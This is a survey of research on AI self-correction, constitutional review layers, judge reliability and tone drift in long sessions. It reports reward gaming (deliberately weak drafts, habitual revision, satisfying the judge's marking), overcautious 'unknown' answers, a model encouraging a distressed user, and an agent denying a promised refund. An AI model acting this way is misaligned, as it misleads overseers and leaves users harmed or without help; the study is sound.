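In 2024, Liu and colleagues proposed that moral self-correction is superficial, in that the instruction gives the model a shortcut to an acceptable answer but leaves the biased associations in place. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on toxic and harmless comments and used it to measure how toxic the activations of Mistral 7B were at each layer. On a scale from 0 to 2, the later layers scored 1.03 at worst and 0.98 at best after correction. In the multiple-choice tests, correction reduced the bias they measured in the attention heads, which move information between tokens, but increased it in the feed-forward layers, where earlier researchers had located stored knowledge.

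A small change in activations can have a large effect on behaviour, however. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in six small models in *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*. They asked each model to revise its reply, then subtracted its average activations on the first reply from those on the revision. The resulting shift pointed in a similar direction to the difference between toxic and harmless text. A request to be more concise produced a weaker match, and random directions produced almost none. When the researchers added the shift to a model's activations during a request with no instruction to correct anything, toxicity fell further than it had with the correction prompt in all six models. This is good evidence that correction changes something that controls how toxic the output is.

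Models follow instructions to revise their outputs, whatever the moral content of those instructions. One revision request cut the toxicity of Qwen2.5 7B's completions from 0.573 to 0.191. A request to make harmless completions offensive raised toxicity from 0.017 to 0.778. In both cases, nearly all the change came in the first round. These results suggest that moral self-correction is a form of instruction following, so it will be about as good as the instruction the operator writes.

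A model may not be able to tell which of its outputs need correcting. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, gave Mistral 7B two versions of a completion from the same series of corrections and asked which was less toxic. Its accuracy was lower than the share of completions it had made less toxic, so it seemed to improve some text without recognizing the improvement. The comparison is a little unfair, because two versions from late in a series may be almost equally harmless and hard to rank. But after self-correction on the BBQ bias benchmark, the model also got worse at naming the stereotyped group in four of the six kinds of bias tested.

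For a review layer, this second weakness matters more than the state of the hidden layers. A harness that rewrites only faulty replies needs a model that can identify them, and a model that rewrites well on request may not be able to do that. A harness that rewrites every reply needs only the rewriting ability.

### Reflect, step by step

*Reflect* separates the two abilities, because it makes the model score its draft before deciding whether to revise it. The steps are:

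1. The model answers the user with the whole constitution in its prompt.
2. It scores the answer from 1 to 5 on each principle.
3. If any score is below 3, the process continues. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer.
4. The model reasons about the low-scoring principles, writes a critique and then a revised answer, all in one call.

The model revises when its lowest score is below 3, or min(s₁, …, sₙ) < 3 for scores s₁ to sₙ. If its constitution includes the rule about selling to bereaved customers, the broadband company's agent should give the midnight deadline a 1 and rewrite the reply. But a single unjustified low score also triggers a revision. If the model had an independent 2% chance of wrongly giving a sound reply a low score on each of 12 principles, it would revise 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, of sound replies.

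Bell and colleagues wrote two constitutions with unusual principles, so that the models would not already follow them from training. One has 12 principles, including one on offering postcolonial critiques. The other has 10, including ones on referring to major events in US history and keeping a tone consistent with the assistant's earlier replies. They applied the first to 500 single requests from the SafeRLHF dataset and the second to 500 longer conversations from HH-RLHF. Both datasets contain many requests meant to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4.1 scored the results, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a violation.

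| Dataset | Model | Violations in first answer | Violations after Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| SafeRLHF | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| SafeRLHF | Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4.1 mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| HH-RLHF | Mistral 7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

All six reductions are statistically significant. They are also fairer evidence for review than the rewritten answers in Constitutional AI, because the first prompt already contained every principle. But only the critique prompt included a worked example and an instruction to reason about each weakness, so part of the gain may come from better instructions.

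The percentages count each principle separately. With 12 principles, Claude's average fell from 5.7 violations per reply to 1.6, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 0.9 to 0.4. Many replies therefore still broke at least one principle after review.

Revising a reply to satisfy more principles can also make it worse. In one conversation, a parent wanted to motivate a child to do chores. Mistral gave sensible advice, then gave its own reply a score of 1 for lacking US history and revised it. The new version recommended teaching responsibility with examples such as the Great Depression or the Underground Railroad. The fault lay in the constitution, since the model followed it. But an operator who monitored only the violation rate would count the revision as an improvement.

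In another case, the revision probably broke one principle to satisfy another. A student asked Claude about taking notes, and Claude's answer ended with a remark about the Industrial Revolution. Claude scored the answer 3 on the US history principle and 2 on the local resources principle. The revision added campus tutoring centres and library workshops but dropped the historical remark. With a single round, nothing checks the revised answer. A support desk could easily have the same problem if a rewrite that removes a sales deadline also removes the correct refund amount.

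Accuracy on factual questions changed little. GPT-4.1 mini's score on GSM8K stayed at about 95%. Its score on 500 questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, fell from 87.6% to 85.8% when the constitution was added to the prompt, and was still 85.8% after the review.

### What the check costs

Bell and colleagues compared *Reflect* with an adaptation of Self-Refine that used the same principles, on GPT-4.1 mini. They also tried a milder constitution that asked only for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed well.

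| Constitution | Method | Tokens per reply | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 unusual principles | First answer only | 742 | 7.72% |
| 12 unusual principles | Reflect | 3,717 | 3.45% |
| 12 unusual principles | Self-Refine, one round | 7,277 | 1.84% |
| 12 unusual principles | Self-Refine, full loop | 20,744 | 1.40% |
| Honest, helpful, harmless | First answer only | 159 | 0.27% |
| Honest, helpful, harmless | Reflect | 591 | 0.20% |
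| Honest, helpful, harmless | Self-Refine, one round | 4,502 | 0.60% |
| Honest, helpful, harmless | Self-Refine, full loop | 9,267 | 0.53% |

On the 12 principles, Self-Refine removed more violations but used many more tokens. On the milder constitution, it doubled the violation rate while using 28 to 58 times as many tokens as a plain answer. The break-even formula predicts this for a writer that is nearly always right, but the percentages correspond to only 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations out of 1,500 scores, so the increase could be chance.

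The number of tokens needed to avoid each violation is easier to establish. With the unusual principles, *Reflect* used 2,975 extra tokens per reply and prevented about half a violation per reply, or one for every 5,800 extra tokens. With the milder constitution, it used 432 extra tokens per reply but apparently prevented only one violation in 500 replies, or one for about 216,000 extra tokens. A company whose agent already follows its values most of the time is in a similar position to the milder constitution, and should probably review only the conversations where a violation would do real harm.

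Operators can also move some of the computation into training. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on 1,664 answers that *Reflect* had revised. Without any constitution in the prompt, its average score on the 12 principles rose from 1.68 to 4.60 out of 5, close to the 4.65 from the full process. But running *Reflect* with a trained model sometimes gave worse results than running it with an ordinary one. They suggest this may be because the trained models had learned to mention principles by name, so superficial answers passed the self-evaluation.

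### Training the critique into one pass

A later method by much the same team trains the model to review well. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a draft, decides whether to keep or revise it, and if necessary writes a critique and a new version, all in one pass. The user sees only the final reply. The researchers wanted the model to apply principles it had never seen, so they paired each training request with a random selection from a pool of 125 principles and held back 16 others for testing.

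The model first learned the format from examples in which GPT-4.1 had written the decisions, critiques and revisions. It then wrote several replies to each request and received a reward for each:

R = w₁·format + w₂·draft + w₃·revision + w₄·both + w₅·rank + w₆·length

The weights w set the importance of each part. A judge model compares the draft with one from the original, untrained model, giving 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. It also compares the revision with the draft, but the penalty for a loss is capped. The "both" term adds 2 if the model wins both comparisons, "rank" depends on how the final reply compares with the others in its group, and "length" is a penalty for exceeding 512 tokens. Without the draft comparison, a model could earn a reward by writing a bad draft on purpose and then improving it.

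The formula also encourages unnecessary revision. With equal weights, a model that writes a better draft than the original model and keeps it earns 1 from the draft, revision and "both" terms. If it revises the draft and the judge prefers the new version, it earns 4. After training, the models revised 91% to 100% of their drafts, compared with 21% to 99% for the untrained models when prompted to use *Reflect*.

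Claude Opus 4.8 then judged pairs of replies on the 16 unseen principles, with ties counting as half a win. The trained models won 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with the same models given only a constitution in the prompt. The table compares the trained models with prompted reflection and gives changes in the violation rate in percentage points.

| Model | Wins against prompted reflection | Wins when both revised | Violations, compared with constitution in prompt | Violations, compared with prompted reflection |
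|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% | −5.3 | −3.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% | −4.6 | −3.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% | −8.2 | −5.4 |

All the changes in violations are significant except Qwen's small increase. The column for cases where both methods revised is a better measure of whether the critiques improved. In that column, Mistral and Tulu kept nearly all of their advantage, while the two Olmo models lost most of theirs. The Olmo models' remaining leads could be due to chance, so their gains seem to have come mainly from revising more often.

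Length may explain some of the rest. The trained models' final replies were about twice as long on average as those from prompted reflection. When Bell and colleagues counted only cases where the trained model's reply was no longer than the one it was compared with, Mistral and Tulu still won about three quarters of the time, but Olmo 3 7B won only 45%.

The benefit was smaller in unfamiliar fields. On medical and financial principles, only Mistral and Tulu had significantly fewer violations than the same models with a constitution in the prompt. Qwen had slightly more violations in finance than with prompted reflection.

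The method used an average of 2,148 tokens per request, compared with 3,487 for prompted reflection and 961 for a plain answer. It can still cost more than prompted reflection, because most of the tokens in prompted reflection are input, which providers usually charge less for. The trained models write 1,424 tokens of output, compared with 805 for prompted reflection. Based on these averages, the trained models are cheaper than prompted reflection only if an output token costs less than about 3.2 times as much as an input token.

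A test on BBQ shows that models can revise too readily. Besides its ambiguous questions, BBQ has versions in which the text identifies the right person. Bell and colleagues gave the models a constitution against stereotyping, which told them to answer "unknown" if the context didn't settle the question. When the context did settle it, the constitution lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 86.9% to 48.8%. The trained model answered "unknown" almost regardless of the evidence, and its accuracy was 5.4%.

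The moral self-correction experiments used only the ambiguous questions, on which a model that always answers "unknown" gets full marks, so they could not have detected overuse of that answer. A company that tests its value reviewer only on bad replies would make the same mistake. Its reviewer might learn to remove every offer and date from replies to bereaved customers, including the date of a refund they had asked about.

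### Separate reviewers for values

In all of these methods, the model that wrote the reply also reviews it. In their work on recognizing toxic text, Liu and colleagues also tried a separate reviewer. Mistral 7B answered the ambiguous BBQ questions and completed the RealToxicity sentences, then revised its responses over five rounds. In some runs it received only a general instruction to avoid bias or toxicity. In others, a larger DeepSeek model criticized Mistral's answers without giving its own.

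| Arrangement | Average accuracy on 11 kinds of bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.9% | 0.053 |
| Self-correction | 95.0% | 0.043 |
| Self-correction with written reasoning | 98.9% | 0.043 |
| Feedback from a separate model | 99.2% | 0.022 |

The separate reviewer beat plain self-correction on all 12 tests. On the bias questions, though, asking Mistral to reason in writing closed almost the whole gap without a second model. The reviewer's clearest advantage was on toxicity, which it halved compared with either kind of self-correction. The reviewer was probably a much stronger model, so the experiment doesn't show that the gains came from using a separate reviewer.

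Combining reasoning with outside feedback made the toxicity result slightly worse, at 0.029. Liu and colleagues found that Mistral's next answer depended more on its own earlier reasoning than on the reviewer's comments, even when the comments were more useful.

An operator could also assign one reviewer to each principle. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested something close to this at Cisco. They wrote a separate constitution for each of several kinds of harmful content and had models from different developers check whole conversations against one constitution at a time. The constitution for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with required elements, exceptions and worked examples.

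Three models reading these documents disagreed less often than three people did. In a safety benchmark, the models disagreed about non-violent crime in 84 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 301 for the people. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 38 for the models and 43 for the people. Some people had treated the categories as alternatives and rejected one because another seemed to fit better. A model that considers only one category can't make that mistake, which is a good argument for giving each reviewer a single principle.

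The experiment measured how consistently models label conversations. It did not test whether their verdicts led to better replies, or compare a reviewer for each category with one reviewer for all of them. Separate reviewers would also repeat much of the input, since each needs the conversation as well as its own document. For the Thursday reply, it probably makes sense to start with one call that checks a short list of principles, then add a separate reviewer for any principle the combined check often misses.

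### Whether the judge is right

Consistent judges can still be wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and a detailed document could lead them all to the same wrong interpretation. The strongest check is to compare their verdicts with people's.

In the survey for *Reflect*, people agreed with the GPT-4.1 judge on whether a reply violated a principle 81% to 89% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but if violations were rare in the sample, a judge that never reported any would also agree with people most of the time. A systematic preference in the judge might distort the comparison of first and revised answers, whereas random errors would have little effect. Bell and colleagues think the judge probably favours replies that refer to each principle explicitly, and a critique that lists neglected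 principles encourages such replies. The model's self-evaluation also used the same five-point scale as the judge, so revision may partly have taught it to satisfy that form of marking. The reported survey results don't show whether people also saw fewer violations after revision.

GPT-4.1 also comes from the same family as GPT-4.1 mini, one of the models it judged. A bias toward models from its own family can't explain the whole result, since Claude and Mistral improved as well, and each comparison was between two answers by the same model. Self-attribution bias is more of a concern in the self-evaluation step, where a model rates a draft it has just written.

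For *Reflect-Reasoning*, the judge came from a different company than the model that guided training, and 162 people checked its verdicts. On the unseen principles, the majority of people agreed with the judge in 96.6% of comparisons between the trained model and the constitution-only version. When the trained model was compared with prompted reflection, they agreed in only 60.7% of 28 comparisons, with three possible verdicts. People still preferred the trained model 77% of the time, compared with 84% for the judge. The overall result looks sound, although many individual verdicts were doubtful. A judge can be reliable enough to compare two systems over hundreds of replies but too unreliable to decide whether a single reply should go to a customer.

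Long constitutions made judging harder. When the judge used all 53 principles on legal questions, it rated the trained Qwen model about level with the constitution-only version (48.7% wins). When it used a selection of 12, the trained model won only 15.8% of the time. Bell and colleagues left the legal results out of their main findings because they did not trust the judge on those questions.

A judge that shares the writer's limitations can still be useful for training. When the original version of Tulu replaced the stronger judge, the trained model won 79.7% of comparisons against prompted reflection in Claude's evaluation. It won 86.9% with the stronger judge and 64.4% after learning only the format and examples.

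### Principles the constitution leaves out

A reviewer that follows a constitution closely may ignore any fault the constitution doesn't mention. The judge that trained the *Reflect-Reasoning* models was told to consider only the listed principles, so the models got no reward for noticing anything else. This rule is reasonable for comparing replies fairly, but it could make a reviewer too literal.

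Less tightly controlled reviewers fall back on standards learned in training. When Bell and colleagues first ran Self-Refine with their unusual constitution, the model sometimes ignored it and criticized replies for lacking general qualities such as helpfulness. This lowered the scores, so they rewrote the prompts to prevent it. In a company's review layer, a reviewer with the same tendency might catch a cruel reply that no rule covers, or it might override a rule that the company chose deliberately. One way to keep the benefit is to ask the reviewer to report any serious concern the rules don't cover, and to send those concerns to a person instead of revising the reply automatically.

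Berlin and Swanda use disagreement between models to find gaps. When models from different developers reach different verdicts on the same conversation, another model traces the conflict to an unclear passage and proposes a change, which a person accepts or rejects. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real conversations. With the full documents, the most capable models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000, although GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, disagreed about ten times as often. Berlin and Swanda work for a company that sells AI security products, but they did not use either test dataset to refine the documents.

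This method finds unclear rules more easily than missing ones. If the broadband company's constitution covers pressure on vulnerable customers but doesn't mention earlier promises, every reviewer could agree that the reply passes once the deadline is removed, even though the customer still wouldn't get her €84.

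## Measuring contradiction and tone drift over long sessions

A rule about keeping promises would help only if the reviewer could find an earlier promise and compare it with the current draft. Detecting a change of tone also requires comparing the draft with earlier replies. Researchers have several ways to make such comparisons over long sessions, but most built their measures to study how models change rather than to review replies. Many measure persona drift, a broader change in how a model presents itself that includes its tone, stance and role.

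### Ways to measure a change

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that played patients, students and chat partners. Their judge model J compares two texts and returns 1 if they are consistent and 0 if they are not. If P is the description of the persona and r₁, r₂ and so on are the model's replies, two of their measures are

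prompt-to-line = average of J(P, rₜ) over all replies

line-to-line = average, from the second reply on, of the lowest J(rᵢ, rₜ) for any earlier reply rᵢ

The second measure takes the lowest value, so the Thursday reply would score 0 even if it contradicted only Monday's message. The phrase "Easy peasy" would lower the first measure if P included the company's style guide.

Comparing every pair of replies takes more computation as a conversation grows, and the chance of a false alarm rises too. A conversation with 60 replies has 1,770 pairs. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of pairs as contradictions, independently, it would have a 45% chance of wrongly flagging the last reply, which it compares with 59 others.

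Another method is to repeat the same questions during a conversation. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked a model about its persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and again at intervals. They converted each answer A into an embedding E(A), a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

drift = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(later answer))

The result is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and rises as they diverge. It measures how much the answer changed, whether or not the change was a fault.

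Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, asked models questions at several points in a session and had a judge rate the answers. Because asking a question can alter the rest of a session, they asked it in a copy of the session, which they then discarded. The judge rated each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the cautious register of a typical assistant. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language could get a 3 if it began by disclaiming preferences, but got a 0 if it simply chose Python. They also counted features that need no judge, such as hedging phrases, dashes and paragraph breaks, and the main pattern in those counts broadly matched the ratings.

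*Drift No More?* (2025) compared a model's probabilities for each token with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, on the same conversation. The difference did not keep growing as the conversation went on.

None of these measures shows by itself whether a change was appropriate. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a conceptual paper, proposes that a system should keep its register unless the context or an explicit request calls for a different one. A support agent has good reason to become gentler with a bereaved user, but a drift score would count that change too. *ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of conversations in which the tone changes to suit the user while the meaning stays the same. The dataset was built to model changes in tone, but it could also help test whether a reviewer leaves welcome changes alone.

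### Drift in long coding sessions

Ding and colleagues collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI. Forty-eight of the sessions were software work, and most of the others were research or writing. The longest had 2,484 user turns.

For the broadest comparison, they gave 23 models the same Claude Code session of 9,643 agent steps and asked five questions at 12 points. As a control, each model also answered after meaningless filler text with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap, which is the average rating after filler minus the average rating after the real session, was at least 0.30 for 17 of the 23 models. The table shows some of the range.

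| Model | Rating after filler | Rating after real session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

A gap can be small because the model's tone stays the same in both conditions, as Llama's cautious tone did, or because its rating after filler is already so low that it has little room to fall, as with Opus 4.1. Opus also did badly on a separate test that required one command and nothing else, where its replies were typically about eight times as long after the real session as after filler. An operator who relied only on the questions would have concluded that Opus was stable.

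All 23 models read a session in which Claude was the assistant, so for models from other developers, the gap measures how much they pick up another model's manner. They might drift more or less in their own sessions.

The change in tone often came early in a session, so a company that reviews tone only in its longest conversations would miss much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps and 0.68 after 25. Shuffled text from the session, or text from an unrelated real session, had about the same effect as the session itself. This suggests the models were responding to real working text in general, not gradually forgetting their instructions.

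Compaction did not help either. When a session gets too long, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, which the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no meaningful change.

### How far the judges agreed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, too, are more reliable as judges on averages than on single replies. They gave the same rating to 61.1% of 190 answers and came within one point of each other on 93.7%. Cohen's kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But both found an average gap of 0.32 on this sample. They disagreed about whether Haiku 4.5 had drifted at all when there were five answers per condition, but with 125 per condition, one put the gap at 0.90 and the other at 0.82.

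Averaged scores can still leave it unclear whether a model drifted. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, their main judge found a gap of 0.165. But the averages from five judges ranged from −0.116 to 0.166, and their combined estimate was 0.037, so this model may hardly have drifted. The judges agreed, however, that Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a September 2026 extension, the main judge's gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and about zero for GPT-6, so newer models are not consistently more stable.

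### Reminders and placebos

A short reminder raised the ratings almost to the maximum. It consisted of four messages totalling about 78 tokens. One told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, another asked it to reply with a single command and no introduction, and the other two were scripted replies from the assistant. To test whether the content mattered, Ding and colleagues compared the reminder with placebos that had the same structure but dealt with unrelated matters, such as converting kilometres to metres. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5 in 10 sessions.

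| Inserted text | Average rating, 0 to 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebos (3) | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| Reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| Same instructions stated twice, without an example | 2.99 |

The placebos account for part of the improvement, so any short, disciplined exchange seems to act as a partial reset. On tests of output format, such as writing a table in a fixed layout, a placebo worked about as well as the reminder. The model complied 82.1% of the time with no insertion, 90.2% with the reminder and 89.4% with a placebo.

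The reminder's content clearly mattered more for register, but "restored" may be the wrong word for its effect. The reminder told the model to deny having preferences, and the model was then asked about them. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.47 after filler but scored 3 after the reminder, well above its level without drift. The reminder also raised the ratings of models that had not drifted. The simplest explanation is that the models followed a recent instruction.

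The reminder is still useful to an operator who knows which register they want. Sonnet 4.5 kept the maximum rating for 20 more turns without another reminder, and with Sonnet 5, the reminder still outperformed a placebo about 100 messages later. Repeating the session's original goal worked less well, and its effect faded. The reminder also worked somewhat better when placed among recent messages than in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions at the start of the context.

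### Topics that move a model away from its usual role

Drift also depends on what the user talks about. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured drift inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer questions in its usual assistant role and as up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost or a bard. They then subtracted the average activations for the characters from those for the assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along this axis measures how close the model is to its usual role.

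The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed near their usual role when helping with coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next reply was to that role, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. The latest message therefore seems to matter more than a slow build-up.

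Emotional disclosure was one cause of drift, so the customer's news about her husband could shift the agent's manner in the reply where it matters most. This is more of a warning than a prediction, because the tests used simulated users and open, non-frontier models without reasoning.

To correct the drift, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping. If h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the axis and τ is the lowest acceptable position along it, the method replaces h with

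h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along v, if v has length 1. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the method adds 2 units in the direction of v. If the position is 6, the method changes nothing. The researchers did this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, with no loss on four tests of ability. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimums and reported the best, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new prompts. The evidence for long conversations consists of individual cases. In one, Llama encouraged a distressed user who wanted to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, its replies acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people.

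Correcting the activations may not correct the tone. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back along the same axis after a coding session. Its activations moved toward the normal assistant, but its rating for register fell by 0.24. They used a single layer and a constant push instead of capping, so a better version might still work. Still, the result suggests that measuring a model's position on this axis is a poor substitute for reading its reply.

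### Training for a consistent persona

Abdulhai and colleagues wanted simulated users to stay in character, because a model playing a depressed patient, for example, might become cheerful after a few turns of advice. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning, using the prompt-to-line score of each reply as the reward. Compared with the untrained model, the score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. It stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

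The main test used the same measure as the reward, so the model may partly have learned what the judge accepts. People also rated ten dialogues from the trained model and found it more consistent. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the judge agreed with people, but in each set of figures the judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another.

This training addresses tone and role more than contradiction. The reward compares each reply with a fixed description, not with earlier replies, so a support model could stay formal while contradicting what it said earlier about the refund. A model playing a patient scores well even if the patient never responds to good advice, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalize justified shifts in tone.

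Luo and Laban reduced drift without any training by relabelling the speakers in the conversation history. They stored each message with its speaker's name, then replaced the names with "self" and "partner" from the point of view of the model about to write. With ordinary role labels, models sometimes began to echo the other speaker. The new labels eliminated echoing in a human check and reduced drift for all three models tested. Labels also changed how models used text in the experiments on apparent authorship.

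### Finding contradictions in long stories

Stories offer the best evidence on whether a model can find contradictions across a long text. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a checker built from OpenAI's o4-mini. The checker searches a story for one category of error at a time, pairs passages that might conflict, decides whether they do and quotes the evidence. It found 55% of the 1,000 errors planted in 200 stories, and 88.4% of its findings were correct. Two professional web novelists found only 17.1%, but they were paid $1 per story and read all 200 within two days, so more careful readers would probably do better.

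About 72 of the checker's findings matched no planted error, though some may have been real mistakes by the model that wrote the stories. Every story had planted errors, so the test doesn't directly measure how often the checker raises false alarms on stories without errors. But in 1,990 stories by GPT-5, the checker reported an average of 0.09 errors per story, so at most about 9% of them can have triggered a false alarm.

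*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used prompts from the same benchmark, but with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. It found 5.4 kinds of error per 10,000 words in stories that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in one pass, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5 in the earlier work. A newer model is unlikely to make nearly 50 times as many mistakes. Either the first judge misses most natural errors, which may be subtler than planted ones, or the second is far too strict. A contradiction count is therefore meaningful only when compared with other counts from the same judge.

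When a judge read stories of 50,000 or 100,000 words in full, it reported far fewer contradictions per word, apparently because it could not list them all. Wan and Chen solved this by putting a marker near the end and asking only for contradictions that appear after it, while letting the judge use the whole story as evidence. In a test with planted errors, the judge's recall for explicit contradictions did not drop, even with 100,000 words before the marker. A support desk can likewise ask whether the new draft conflicts with anything earlier in the conversation, instead of asking for every contradiction.

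### Critics for tone

There is much less evidence on tone. Li and colleagues' categories include tone inconsistencies and style shifts, but the overall recall of 55% combines these with errors of fact, time, character and setting. Style errors were almost uncorrelated with the other kinds, so a reply that passes a factual check may still have the wrong tone.

Li and colleagues suggest that local checks may be enough for style. They found that confusions of narrative perspective appeared at an average distance of 4.7% of the story from the passage they conflicted with, compared with 31.0% for geographical contradictions. They don't give a distance for tone. Checking a few recent messages seems reasonable for catching a phrase like "Easy peasy", but it would miss a gradual change in register.

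*Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a drift detector for coding agents that needs no access to the model's weights. The user supplies positive examples of desired behaviour and negative examples of mistakes already flagged, such as inventing an earlier agreement. A company could write similar examples of its house style, though detecting drift does not by itself improve a reply.

None of these studies tests a critic that flags and rewrites replies whose tone has drifted, and counts its catches, false alarms and successful rewrites. The closest test is probably *Reflect*, described earlier, whose constitution for longer conversations included a principle on consistent tone. But its violation rate combines that principle with nine others. The case for a tone critic therefore rests mainly on models' ability to follow a style instruction, and a reminder relies on the same ability.

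### How much history to show the reviewer

A reviewer has to read the conversation to find the broken promise, but reading it may also influence the reviewer. In the 23-model test, a session written with one model changed the manner of many others, so a reviewer from another developer could also be affected.

That risk may be smaller for a reviewer than for the agent. The models in that test received the session as their own conversation, but a reviewer can receive it as a quoted transcript. Even if a reviewer's own tone has drifted, it might still recognize that a reply is too casual. These experiments did not measure either effect.

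An operator has intermediate choices too.

| Reviewer receives | What it can check in the Thursday reply | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and style guide | "Easy peasy" | The promise, the bereavement and any request for a lighter tone |
| Draft, style guide and a list of promises and relevant facts | All three faults, if the list is complete | Anything the list omits |
| Draft, style guide and full transcript | All three faults | Details buried in a long text |

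The second choice depends on who writes the list. In Wan and Chen's story-writing system, the model records each character's current state, past events and unresolved promises after every chapter. A promise stays on the list until the story fulfils it. The model can also search earlier chapters. At 20,000 words, this system produced 8.35 contradictions per 10,000 words. Removing the structured record raised the rate to 9.40, and removing the ability to consult or correct earlier text raised it to 9.79. A system that rewrote a plain summary after each chapter produced 10.92, because each rewrite could drop or alter a detail.

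The same thing could happen when a harness compacts a support conversation. The agent might keep the tone it had drifted into but lose the exact wording of a promise it made on Monday. Recording the promise in a separate entry, such as "€84 refund to card, promised Monday, not yet paid", would be safer than relying on the summary.

Suppose such a list includes 90% of promises, and a reviewer notices 80% of conflicts with the promises on it. The reviewer would then catch 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, of all conflicts, so giving it the full transcript instead is better only if it would catch more than 72% that way. That may be hard in a long conversation, because the best reviewer in Song's experiments found 53% of contradictions planted within a single piece of work. The company could also give the reviewer both the list and a tool to search the transcript, so that it could check the exact wording and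 look for promises the list missed.

Checking tone requires less material than checking for contradictions. One call could check the draft against the style guide and the last few messages, while another checks it against the list. Neither call needs the agent's private reasoning, which did not consistently help critics in the harness comparison.

### Review compared with the alternatives

For tone alone, a reminder is the obvious first choice. It uses a few dozen tokens, works on closed models and has direct evidence to support it, at least for a register that the operator can describe. The company could add "Reply formally, and acknowledge any loss the customer has mentioned" just after each customer message.

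Training and activation capping avoid an extra call for each reply, but the developer has to do the work in advance. Capping also requires access to the model's activations, so most companies that use a closed model can't use it. Either method may be worth the effort for a developer that wants its model to stay calm with distressed users across many products, but hardly for a single company that prefers formal replies.

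None of these three alternatives checks whether a statement is true. A reminder to honour earlier promises may prompt the agent to look for them, and a list in its context would make them easier to find, so the company should try both before adding a reviewer. But if the agent still denies the €84 refund, only comparing the draft with the promise and the refund record will catch the mistake before the customer reads it.

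## Reports from deployed review systems

The fullest reports on review layers in daily use come from software teams. A programmer or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, and the team checks it before merging it into the shared code. AI now does much of this checking. The code-hosting site GitHub has run more than 60 million reviews with its Copilot tool, and more than one in five reviews on the site involve an agent, according to figures collected in *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026).

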